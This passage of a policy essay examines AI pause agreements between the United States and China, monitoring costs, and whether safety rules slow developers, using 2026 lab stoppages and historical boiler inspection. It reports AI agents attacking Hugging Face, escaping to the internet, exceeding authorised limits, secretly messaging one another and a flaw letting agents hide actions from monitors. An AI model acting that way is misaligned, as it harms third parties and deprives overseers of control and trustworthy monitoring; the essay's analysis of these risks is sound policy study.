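where δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If diffusion initially supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress, catching up takes about twice as long as the original lead.

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption, though. Gan takes both it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, then calculates that the two would be consistent if diffusion accounted for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share.

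During the pause, neither country's models improve, but both keep adding chips, so a country that starts cheating later has more compute to cheat with. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started on the first day of the pause, 8.61 months if it started after a year, and 5.74 months if it started after two. This catch-up time is the leader's response window, the time it has to discover the violation and restart its own research.

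Whether the agreement survives depends on how tempting cheating is. Gan gives each country these payoffs:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

The model assumes that each country values survival at 1 and control over the technology at 4, and expects half of that control if both develop it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one develops, and 40% if both do. Pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.2, and developing lowers it by 0.8. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

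A country gets 2.5 if it keeps the agreement and 3.2 if it cheats and its rival doesn't find out in time. If the rival does find out in time, both go back to racing and the country that cheated gets 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. If the rival has 12 months to discover cheating, inspections that would take an average of 31 months to expose it are enough to deter it. If the rival has less time, inspections have to work faster, which costs more.

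Each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, so it will pay no more than that for monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, this buys inspections that would expose a cheat in 18 months on average, with a 32% chance of doing so within 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, after which the pause would be due to end before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the catch-up time would need to be at least 13.8 months, and it is shorter than that even at the start.

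A 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a government that cheated would still escape discovery 68% of the time. Military planners would probably want a better chance of catching it. Reducing the chance of escape to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, at a cost of about 5.2, more than three times what each country gains from the agreement.

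The threat to restart is credible in this example because a leader that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting. But a government that is more afraid of racing may not carry out the threat. When Gan replaces the chosen catastrophe risks with those from the baseline takeoff scenario, the leader would rather let the follower get ahead than join a race with an 80% chance of catastrophe. No amount of monitoring can deter the follower until month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less deadly. The agreement then works only until month 10.4.

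The problem remains even if the full-speed takeoff carries a 25% risk instead of 75%. The threat is then credible immediately, but the countries gain so little from pausing that they would pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1.

### Rivals of similar strength

In Gan's model, the follower depends heavily on what it learns from the leader. A follower with as much compute as the leader could rely on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes. It would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months rather than 12, so the leader would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter it. Such an agreement could not start at the baseline cost of monitoring, but it could at half that cost.

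If the two countries also have equally good models, either one moves ahead as soon as it cheats. Inspectors can't prevent that, so the agreement can last only if a small lead isn't decisive. Gan finds that the agreement can hold until month 12.4 if a decisive lead requires the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, but can't hold at all if six months is enough.

The table shows how other assumptions affect the date.

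| Change to Gan's baseline | Last month when the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |
| The leader's window for cheating also shrinks as compute grows | 12.4 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

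Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause itself safer, which gives each country more to lose by ending it.

The real rivals may be closer in compute than those in Gan's baseline, where the follower does only as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support. Epoch AI estimates that China has 10% of world AI compute and the United States has 72%, which puts China's total at about 14% of the American one. If both countries devoted the same share to research and used it equally well, Gan's results would put the last workable date between month 2.5 and month 8. This comparison is rough because national totals don't show how much compute each developer has, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad.

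Gan says that no evidence supports the values assigned to survival and control. The cost of monitoring is also an assumption, as is the idea that a country loses its strategic position once its rival overtakes it. In the simulation, the leader still completes the takeoff first, at month 39.6, even if the follower cheats from the beginning and the leader doesn't respond until the pause ends. If only finishing first mattered, cheating would not be decisive. Governments shouldn't plan around month 18.9, but the reason the window shrinks is more convincing, because it requires only that compute keeps growing while the models don't improve.

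### Plan A, the MIRI proposal and START

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would need a much longer pause than the one in Gan's example. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause AI development at the level of the best human experts in 2035, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each would declare its compute, let inspectors count its chips, train models only in audited data centres, and make its research transparent.

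The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes Plan S, an international agreement to halt frontier development. Scher's and Barnett's work on verification shows that such a halt might require inspectors to enforce limits on research as well as compute.

A five-year pause would be more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's baseline. Gan suggests that countries could require faster detection as the pause went on, restart earlier, or add other safeguards. In the model, the window shrinks because compute grows, so countries could also stop adding compute, although better algorithms could still help a cheater catch up faster.

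Rivals have complied with demanding agreements before. In the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the United States and the Soviet Union each accepted limits of 1,600 missiles and bombers combined and 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules. Inspectors from each side visited the other's bases. In a 1989 American assessment, which Gan cites, verification included gathering information, judging whether a violation mattered, and judging whether the government could respond in time. Governments would need to do the same to verify an AI agreement.

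However, slow detection was much less of a problem for START than it would be for an AI pause. Each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have escaped retaliation by hiding a few dozen missiles. A hidden missile also doesn't become more powerful in storage, whereas a country that waits to cheat on an AI pause will have more chips to cheat with. Rough equality between the rivals made missile limits easier to accept, but in Gan's model it makes an agreement harder to keep.

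Inspecting data centres would also differ from inspecting missiles, which have no customers who need to keep using them during a treaty. Data centres would go on serving millions of people throughout a pause, so inspectors would have to tell permitted uses of a chip from forbidden ones.

### Whether domestic restraint hands the lead to China

Until the United States and China have an agreement, any American limit on AI development is unilateral with respect to China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American developers must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

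Gan's model supports this concern if the restraint is severe. Without a foreign rival, the best common rule for the leading country's developers was a research share of 0.06%. If they followed that rule with a foreign rival racing behind them, they would lose the lead after about 13.6 months, compared with 12 months if they halted completely.

More moderate limits don't have this effect. In the baseline, the leader keeps its lead indefinitely if its developers devote at least 0.86% of their compute to research. That figure is low because the follower does so little research, but a more cautious calculation also supports a 15% cap. If China used half of its 10% share of world compute for research, that would be 5% of the world total. Under the cap, the United States would still use 15% of its 72% share, or almost 11% of the world total. The cap would narrow the American lead but wouldn't necessarily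 end it unless Chinese researchers used their compute more than twice as well.

Lifland and colleagues answer the China objection by arguing that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones. Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil, and worse algorithms and models to steal. Some evidence suggests that this matters, such as the 16 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese developers. If diffusion really supplies 81% of a follower's progress, slowing the leader would slow the follower considerably.

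The reply depends heavily on that unmeasured share. If the follower were eight months behind instead of six and still needed 12 months to catch up, diffusion would account for 58% of its progress in the simplified model. The reply also weakens as the gap closes, because a follower that has nearly caught up has little left to copy. It may then be fast enough to overtake without copying.

Even if China never takes first place, a narrower lead would give the United States less time to respond if it later needed to. Gan tests a limit of 5% for research and 25% for safety, matching Lifland and colleagues' example of minimum shares. The leader stays ahead in this test, but at one point the follower could catch up in 4.5 months if the leader stopped. In a full-speed race, catching up would always take at least 9.9 months.

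When the follower is racing, some rules lower the global probability of catastrophe and others raise it. The 5% limit cuts it from 80% to 41%. A ceiling on monthly risk raises it to 97%, and a delay on using new models in research raises it to 87%, although both rules make the leader's own development safer. They slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff, when models are most dangerous, so the follower catches up when its models are very capable and its safety research is weaker. A limit on compute spreads the delay more evenly across the takeoff.

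These results complicate the plan to move gradually towards a risk limit, which Lifland and colleagues consider ideal. The plan might work well if China were bound by something similar, and they recommend moving to international pacing as early as possible. A cap on compute looks safer as a purely American rule, but its benefit depends on the danger ending when the leader finishes. If the danger continues, the 5% limit leaves an 86% probability of catastrophe, compared with 99% in a race.

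The United States could also slow the follower directly. In Gan's model, halving diffusion, for instance through better protection against theft, adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which chip controls might achieve, adds 1.3 months. IFP wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation to give the United States more time to manage the risks. Such measures give the leader more time to detect cheating, but they could also make talks harder because China may see them as a reason to distrust an agreement.

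### What the United States and China have agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round in the United States in September. Later that month, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The governments scheduled another round for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

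In the short September agreement, each government promised to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to establish the channel, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither government's statement defines an incident. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites the technology analyst Paul Triolo, who expects that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on.

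Chinese commentators have proposed going further. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in their November AI dialogue?") that the two sides define major risks and set deadlines for reporting incidents, with consequences for failing to report. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent had already said he expected to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

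Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting mentions this. According to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but did not explain what they would contain or when they would take effect.

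The publicly announced terms do not limit the speed of development, cap compute or let either country inspect the other's data centres. They also leave out the dispute over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports and on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. Separating them may help the dialogue, but an agreement to pause would have to cover chips, because the response window depends on how much compute each side has.

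Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, gives one reason in VOA's report on the incident channel: China is behind, but close enough to believe it can catch up. China may therefore be reluctant to freeze the gap, while the United States has little reason to give up its lead.

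The incident channel could still help avoid misunderstandings, for example if an American developer's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. But it would have to keep working during a political crisis, and a similar arrangement between the two countries' armed forces did not. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that meetings under a 1998 agreement on safety at sea stopped in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024. In Gan's baseline, a follower that started cheating when such a channel closed could overtake the leader long before it reopened.

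## How preventing failures can raise a developer's speed

Failures slow a developer down, because it may have to stop training while it finds and repairs the fault. Most models of competition assume that safety work also slows a developer down. But if a rule prevents enough of these stoppages, it saves more time than it takes, and a developer has reason to adopt it whatever its rivals do.

Sam Altman suggested something similar in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. "We expect confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress," he wrote on X, according to the forum thread *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*. If he is right, a developer that can't show its next training run is safe will have to wait until it can, and better safeguards will shorten the wait.

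### Abiri's case against sacrificing regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) criticises the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He thinks this belief depends on three false assumptions: that a short burst of unregulated speed produces a lasting lead, that oversight slows developers enough to matter, and that being first makes a country safer despite the risks it took to get there.

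On the first, he agrees with Arbel and Tokson that leads in AI don't last. At the start of 2024, America's top model was 9.3% ahead of its closest Chinese rival in one public ranking, but by February 2025 the gap was only 1.7%. A country that dropped its safety rules would therefore be accepting lasting risks for a temporary lead.

Abiri's reply to the second assumption bears most directly on speed. If a company knows in advance which tests it must pass and how long they take, it can plan around them. If enforcement is unpredictable, the company may have to negotiate each case or hold back a product because its liability is unclear. Abiri adds that clear rules attract investors and can help new companies enter a market. Strict standards may also push companies to find better methods, which can offset the cost of compliance, an idea economists call the Porter hypothesis.

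Much of Abiri's evidence comes from other industries, such as finance and medicine, and his evidence about AI is thinner. IBM reports that adopting common standards for recording where data came from cut the time it spent clearing data for use, by 58% for outside data and 62% for its own. IBM measured this saving itself, and it applies to only one step of a project. If clearing data took up a twentieth of a project's time, a 60% cut would save about 3% of the total. Abiri also cites a survey in which investors said they wanted regulatory clarity, but about digital assets rather than AI.

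In one of Abiri's examples, however, regulation slowed a developer down. The Chinese company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot Ernie Bot for about six months while regulators completed a compulsory security assessment. Abiri mentions this to show that China regulates AI too, but the delay was longer than most leads at the frontier last. He says that most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once companies had standard documents to submit. So a rule may cause much shorter delays once everyone knows what it requires.

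Abiri accepts that badly designed regulation slows companies down, but he concludes that a rule's design matters more than whether the rule exists. The Chinese example supports this. However, his argument is mainly about predictability, and the claim that rules save time by preventing failures is narrower.

### A formula for when prevention pays

The following formula is an illustration made for this text and doesn't come from a published model. Let g be the overhead, f the number of failures per month of work, and d the number of months that the developer loses to each failure. In a month of work, the developer makes 1 − g units of progress, and it also loses fd months to failures. That month of work therefore takes up 1 + fd months on the calendar, which gives:

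effective speed = (1 − g)/(1 + fd)

A developer with no overhead and no failures has a speed of 1. Now suppose a rule reduces failures from f₀ to f₁. The developer's speed is 1/(1 + f₀d) without the rule and (1 − g)/(1 + f₁d) with it. The rule makes the developer faster if:

g < (f₀ − f₁)d/(1 + f₀d)

The right-hand side is the break-even overhead, the most overhead the rule can add before it slows the developer down. It equals the share of calendar time the developer would otherwise lose to failures, multiplied by the fraction of failures the rule prevents. A rule that prevents half the failures therefore slows the developer down only if its overhead exceeds half the time now lost to failures.

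Suppose a developer has one failure for every four months of work, and a rule would halve that rate. If each failure sets the developer back two weeks, it loses a ninth of its time without the rule, so the break-even overhead is 5.6%. If each failure sets it back two months, it loses a third of its time, and the break-even overhead is 16.7%.

A rule with an overhead of 10% would raise effective speed from 0.67 to 0.72 (a gain of 8%) with two-month failures, but lower it from 0.89 to 0.85 (a loss of about 5%) with two-week failures. So people who disagree about whether a safety rule slows developers down may really disagree about how much time is lost to each failure.

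Failures enter the formula only through fd, the time lost per month of work. A rule that halves the length of each stoppage therefore helps as much as one that halves the number of failures. For instance, good records of what AI agents did might not prevent a failure, but they could help the developer investigate it and restart sooner.

### When others bear part of the loss

A failure can also take up other people's time. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Each organisation presumably had to check its own systems.

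Other developers could lose time if a government responded to one company's failure by restricting all of them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander argues that governments overreact after disasters, and that even a small AI disaster could affect the industry as the attacks of 11 September 2001 affected aviation. Modest rules now could therefore prevent much stricter ones later.

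Suppose each failure still takes up two months in total, but the developer loses only one of them and its rivals or the public lose the other. If the developer counts only its own lost time, the break-even overhead drops from 16.7% to 10%. A rule with 13% overhead would then lower the developer's own speed by about 3%. If the formula counted everyone's lost time, the same rule would raise speed by about 4%.

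A developer may therefore do too little prevention even when prevention would save more time than it takes. This is the same externality as with hazards, except that the harm is lost time. In the example, a developer that knows how much time it loses to failures has its own reason to adopt any rule that slows it by less than 10%. Someone else would have to require a rule that slows it by between 10% and 16.7%.

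### The stoppages of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its development over safety concerns for the first time, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The company described that pause and a longer hold on its largest training run in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). A second pause followed in September.

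Anthropic described its own stoppage in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing that its models had breached three organisations during tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) covered OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The table lists these stoppages in order.

| Date in 2026 | What stopped | Cause or background | Length |
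|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements | More than two weeks |
| August | Parts of Astra's development, and its release | Signs that Astra might have critical cyber abilities | Several weeks |
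| August | Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and its higher-risk training environments | Breaches of three organisations during misconfigured tests | Several weeks for the training environments |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet | 11 days |
| Late September | OpenAI's planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November |

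Counting calendar days overstates some of these losses. OpenAI wrote in September that the summer pause "did not halt all research", and Forlini reports that work on products for customers continued. If a two-week stoppage halts only half of a company's research, it counts as one week in the formula.

The two-week figure doesn't include all the losses. A significant number of jobs involving Astra or cyber research were still on hold when the two weeks ended, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI was also still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

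OpenAI's two general training pauses add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year. If the pauses had stopped all its research, a rule that prevented half of that loss would have justified an overhead of about 3.4%, and a rule that prevented all of it would have justified about 7%. These are rough figures for an unusual year. A developer would have reason to accept less overhead if it had no stoppages in 2025 and expected none in 2027, and more if it expected more capable models to cause more failures.

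### Which stoppages safeguards could have prevented

After retrospective tests, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards it used for models released to customers would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Before the attack, it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run and test in which models could use tools. This supports the argument for prevention, since the company apparently had a suitable safeguard and needed only to apply it more widely. But the finding comes from OpenAI's own tests, and the right safeguard is much easier to identify after a failure.

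The September failure also looks preventable, because it began with a configuration error. However, it happened only weeks after OpenAI had tightened the isolation of its research systems. That work delayed research in August and didn't prevent another stoppage in September, although it may have made the second stoppage shorter.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in outside software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which the company then fixed. OpenAI could probably have done some of this testing earlier, while training continued. It had said in August that it was investing in continuous tests of this kind.

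Anthropic's breaches happened during misconfigured tests, so more careful checks of the test environments might have prevented them too.

The delay to Astra, by contrast, came from a safety rule rather than a failure by the model, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. According to Forlini, the framework committed OpenAI to pause development at that level until it had worked out further protections. OpenAI could have shortened the delay only by having those protections ready sooner.

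The government did not order this delay. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans. A government-ordered delay could be harder to fit into the formula, because it might outlast the repairs and the company might not be able to shorten it by fixing the problem.

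A check before release found a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI lost a product launch as a result, but releasing the model might have harmed the company more. The case is also a reason to be cautious about good test results. On 1 September, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model so far. In one test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into forbidden systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Within a month, the company had found a later version of Astra too unreliable to release.

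The causes of the two-week pause are not entirely clear. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and described them as part of a wider tightening as models improve. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026), the technology writer M.G. Siegler reports that cynics suspect the companies of wanting to cut spending before they go public, being short of compute, or wanting to shut out competitors. He offers no proof of any of these. But if a company was short of chips anyway, a pause in training set it back less than the dates suggest.

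### What safety rules cost developers

OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards required substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". So safeguards make a developer faster only if they save more time than it takes to introduce and run them.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between types of work. Monitoring uses a smaller share of the company's total compute, because only some of that compute goes to monitored inference. If monitored inference used a quarter of a developer's research compute, monitoring would use another 5%. If it used half, monitoring would use another 10%.

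An overhead of 5% is just below the break-even point in the example with two-week failures, and 10% is well above it. Both are below the break-even point of 16.7% for two-month failures. OpenAI lost 25 days in its two general pauses, and an overhead of 5% would break even only if monitoring prevented almost three-quarters of such losses.

Monitoring can also cause stoppages. Under OpenAI's new rules, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts several teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. In the example with two-week failures, halving the failure rate saves about two days per month of work. Two false alarms a month would cancel this gain if each one stopped all work for a day. In practice, an alarm would usually stop only one job, so the loss should be smaller, but a developer still has to subtract it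 from the time saved.

Estimates of what laws would cost are much lower. Alexander considers testing and disclosure rules like those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. He guesses that METR spends about $5 million a year and Apollo Research about $15 million, and that a large company might need $25 million to do the same work. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1% to that cost.

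People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total cost of about 1%. He thinks outside audits and chip tracking might add another 1%. If the United States could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, these rules would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times. Wilson (2024) had also argued in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* that testing is too cheap, relative to training, to slow innovation.

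Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* objects that direct spending is a poor measure of the burden rules impose. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but the article argues that it slows the company by much more than that. Compliance work requires teams to coordinate, and it may put off the ambitious young researchers whom AI companies want to hire. Rules also tend to grow once an organisation exists to enforce them.

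Alexander replied in a comment on Strange Loop Canon that his 1% already included this kind of friction. That answers part of the objection, but the figure is still based on what unnamed employees told him. The Facebook example is no stronger, because the article doesn't measure how much the lawyers slow the company down, and it says they may prevent enough trouble to be worth it.

If the true overhead is 1%, the rules would offset it by preventing about four days of complete stoppage a year. That is not many, although a rule that only requires disclosure might not prevent any. The safeguards that OpenAI introduced in August address the causes of its failures more directly, but their overhead is probably several times as large.

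The direct cost of dealing with a failure seems small by comparison. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack probably used between $4 million and $15 million of compute. Even $15 million is less than a thousandth of Alexander's estimate of the cost of training. Most of the damage to a developer's speed comes from the work it has to stop.

### Whether rivals gained from OpenAI's stoppages

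The results don't clearly show that OpenAI's stoppages helped its rivals gain on it in the second half of 2026, because OpenAI stayed at or near the top of Epoch AI's index from September to November. It might have been further ahead without the stoppages, though. At the frontier's usual rate of 14 points a year, 25 lost days amount to about one point. That is too small to detect when a single release can raise the record by five points, but it could still change the order when the leaders are level.

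The comparison is also flawed because Anthropic had paused some of its own work in August, so it wasn't working at full speed. A pause in training also affects models released months later, some of which may not be out yet. The record to November supports only the conclusion that a leading developer can stop part of its training for a few weeks, twice in one year, without dropping out of the leading group.

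Safeguards could also improve a developer's position by slowing its rivals, an effect not included in the formula. Alexander points out that a secure data centre that contains a hostile AI also keeps out foreign spies. Strange Loop Canon replies that companies already protect models worth billions of dollars, and that Chinese progress doesn't currently seem to depend on theft. If so, the benefit would be small, at least until a follower relied more on stolen work.

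### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that a developer can recover from every failure. If a model caused a catastrophe, work might never restart, and no value of d would describe the loss. Suppose that one failure in 200 was irreversible. A developer with one failure every four months would have six failures in two years of work, and about a 3% chance that at least one was irreversible. Halving the failure rate would halve that chance. A rule that did this might be worth having even if its overhead made the developer slower.

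A failure also has to be discovered before it can stop anyone's work. Forlini reports that OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another secret messages on a message board for months before the attack on Hugging Face, without the company's staff knowing. The failure didn't delay OpenAI's work during those months. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

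Better detection can therefore make a developer look slower, because the developer stops for problems it would previously have missed. A company that judged its safeguards only by the number of stoppages might conclude that it should monitor less. Monitoring less would save time only until an undetected failure grew too large to miss.

Prevention may also take too long to make up for the time spent introducing it. Suppose a developer makes no progress for a month while it introduces a rule. Afterwards the rule takes up 5% of the developer's capacity and halves the number of failures. If each failure delays the developer by two months, it takes about eight months to catch up with where it would have been without the rule. If each failure causes a two-week delay, catching up takes about 14 years.

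Eight months would be acceptable in an 18-month race like the one in Gan's model, but it is much too long for a company that wants to release the best model in seven weeks, the typical time one model has held the lead. If failures occur at random, about once every four months of work, a developer that skips precautions has about a two-in-three chance of getting through those seven weeks without one. A company that thinks only about the next release could therefore skip precautions and usually avoid a failure, even though precautions would make it faster over several years.

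## Evidence from other industries on safety rules and speed

OpenAI's stoppages all happened within a few months in 2026, which is too short a period to tell whether prevention saves more time than it takes over several years. Older industries have longer records. Boilers, nuclear reactors, aircraft and software services all fail in ways that stop work, and people in each of these industries introduced checks to prevent the failures.

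Industry records usually show whether accidents became rarer after a safety rule was introduced. It is harder to tell whether the rule also made the industry faster, because the industry may have grown for unrelated reasons.

### Steam boilers and their inspectors

In the early nineteenth century, British engineers began running boilers at more than 30 pounds per square inch, about three times the earlier maximum. Higher pressure made power cheaper, but it also burst badly made boilers, and some operators raised it further by putting bricks on the safety valves. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* lists two recorded explosions for 1800–1809 and 483, with 710 deaths, for the 1860s. Part of the increase came from better records and wider use of steam, but between about 1840 and 1869 deaths grew faster than steam horsepower.

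In 1855, steam users in Manchester founded an association to inspect their boilers, partly to keep the government from doing it. Insurers soon sold inspection and coverage together, and the Hartford company brought the idea to the United States in 1866. An insurer that has to pay for an explosion has a good reason to look for faults first. *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (Fitch, about 1916) puts the cost of inspection at roughly half of all premiums. It cites inspection records for 1915 that list about 179,000 defects, about 22,000 of them dangerous.

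The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that insurers can regulate conduct better than governments because they know more and have to compete. The history of British boiler insurance counts against this. Some owners insured their boilers for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, just to get cheap inspections, and an insurer with so little at stake sometimes didn't inspect. Insurers could not shut down a dangerous boiler and could only refuse to renew the policy. Most owners were also reluctant to stop production for a full examination. In 1870, private inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 boilers, less than a fifth of those in use, and witnesses suggested that these belonged mainly to firms that were careful anyway.

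Deaths fell from about 71 a year in the 1860s to about 31 a year between 1882 and 1885, while the use of boilers increased greatly. Bartrip cannot say how much of this was due to inspection. Builders had also begun using mild steel, which is stronger than wrought iron, and an 1880 law made employers liable for more of their workers' injuries.

American boilers were no safer, and Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880. In 1905, an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state then adopted rules for boilers. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a national code in 1914, although some manufacturers opposed limits on pressure. According to ASME, 49 states have since written parts of the code into law.

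A common boiler code could have saved manufacturers time, because local rules differed. For one class of boiler, Wisconsin required a safety factor (bursting pressure divided by working pressure) of 4.5, Detroit 5 and British Columbia 6, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations. How much time a single standard saved is unknown.

flyingpenguin's *No Brakes, No Speed*, a blog post about AI regulation, goes further and claims that steam power grew after the code because buyers could finally trust boilers they hadn't built. The dates don't fit. As ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* notes, Americans already had about 100,000 boilers in service by 1890, and manufacturers were mass-producing them by the turn of the century. The post also asserts that Hartford's inspected boilers failed far less often than others, but it gives no figures. Even if that is true, careful owners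 may simply have been likelier to buy insurance, as they were in Britain.

### Two steamboat laws

American river steamboats provide better evidence, because Congress passed a weak inspection law in 1838 and a strong one in 1852. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) compared explosions with the distance passengers and crew travelled each year.

Under the 1838 law, an inspector's only income from the job was the $5 that boat owners paid for each visit. The law didn't say what inspectors should check, and it had no measurable effect. The 1852 law created a federal inspection service that the government paid for. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They could order changes at any time, and they licensed engineers and pilots.

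Explosions fell sharply. The table compares the actual rate with what Langlois and colleagues would have expected from the trend before the law.

| Year | Explosions per billion person-miles | Expected without the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| 1857 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 1860 | 2.2 | 3.7 |

The gap narrowed because the expected rate was falling. It had dropped by about nine-tenths between 1825 and 1852, mostly because of better equipment and practice. Some of that equipment came into use just before the law, so the law may get credit for part of the equipment's effect. But a drop in 1852 fits the data better than a drop in any other year the researchers tried.

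One of the new devices, a separate pump known as the "doctor", let crews save time more safely. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because crews kept up steam during a stop so that they could leave quickly. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level then fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. The doctor kept the water flowing at the dock, so crews could keep up steam without running the boilers low.

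Steamboat passenger traffic more than doubled in the eight years before the 1852 law and grew by only 37% in the eight years after it. Railways were competing for the same passengers by then, so the slower growth isn't good evidence that the law held the industry back. The law prevented explosions, but there is no sign that it made the industry grow faster.

Some owners, including those in the West, had pushed for a stronger law, with government-paid inspection and licensing of engineers. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have removed each owner's incentive to undercut the others by hiring unqualified engineers. A common rule can prevent that kind of undercutting even if it doesn't make anyone faster.

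Effective inspection can also be expensive. *Running Out of Steam* (2007), a study of federal locomotive inspection, finds that inspectors sharply reduced defects through the 1920s. But its model of 1923–1932 suggests that the safety gains came at a high cost, and safety stopped improving after 1932.

### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

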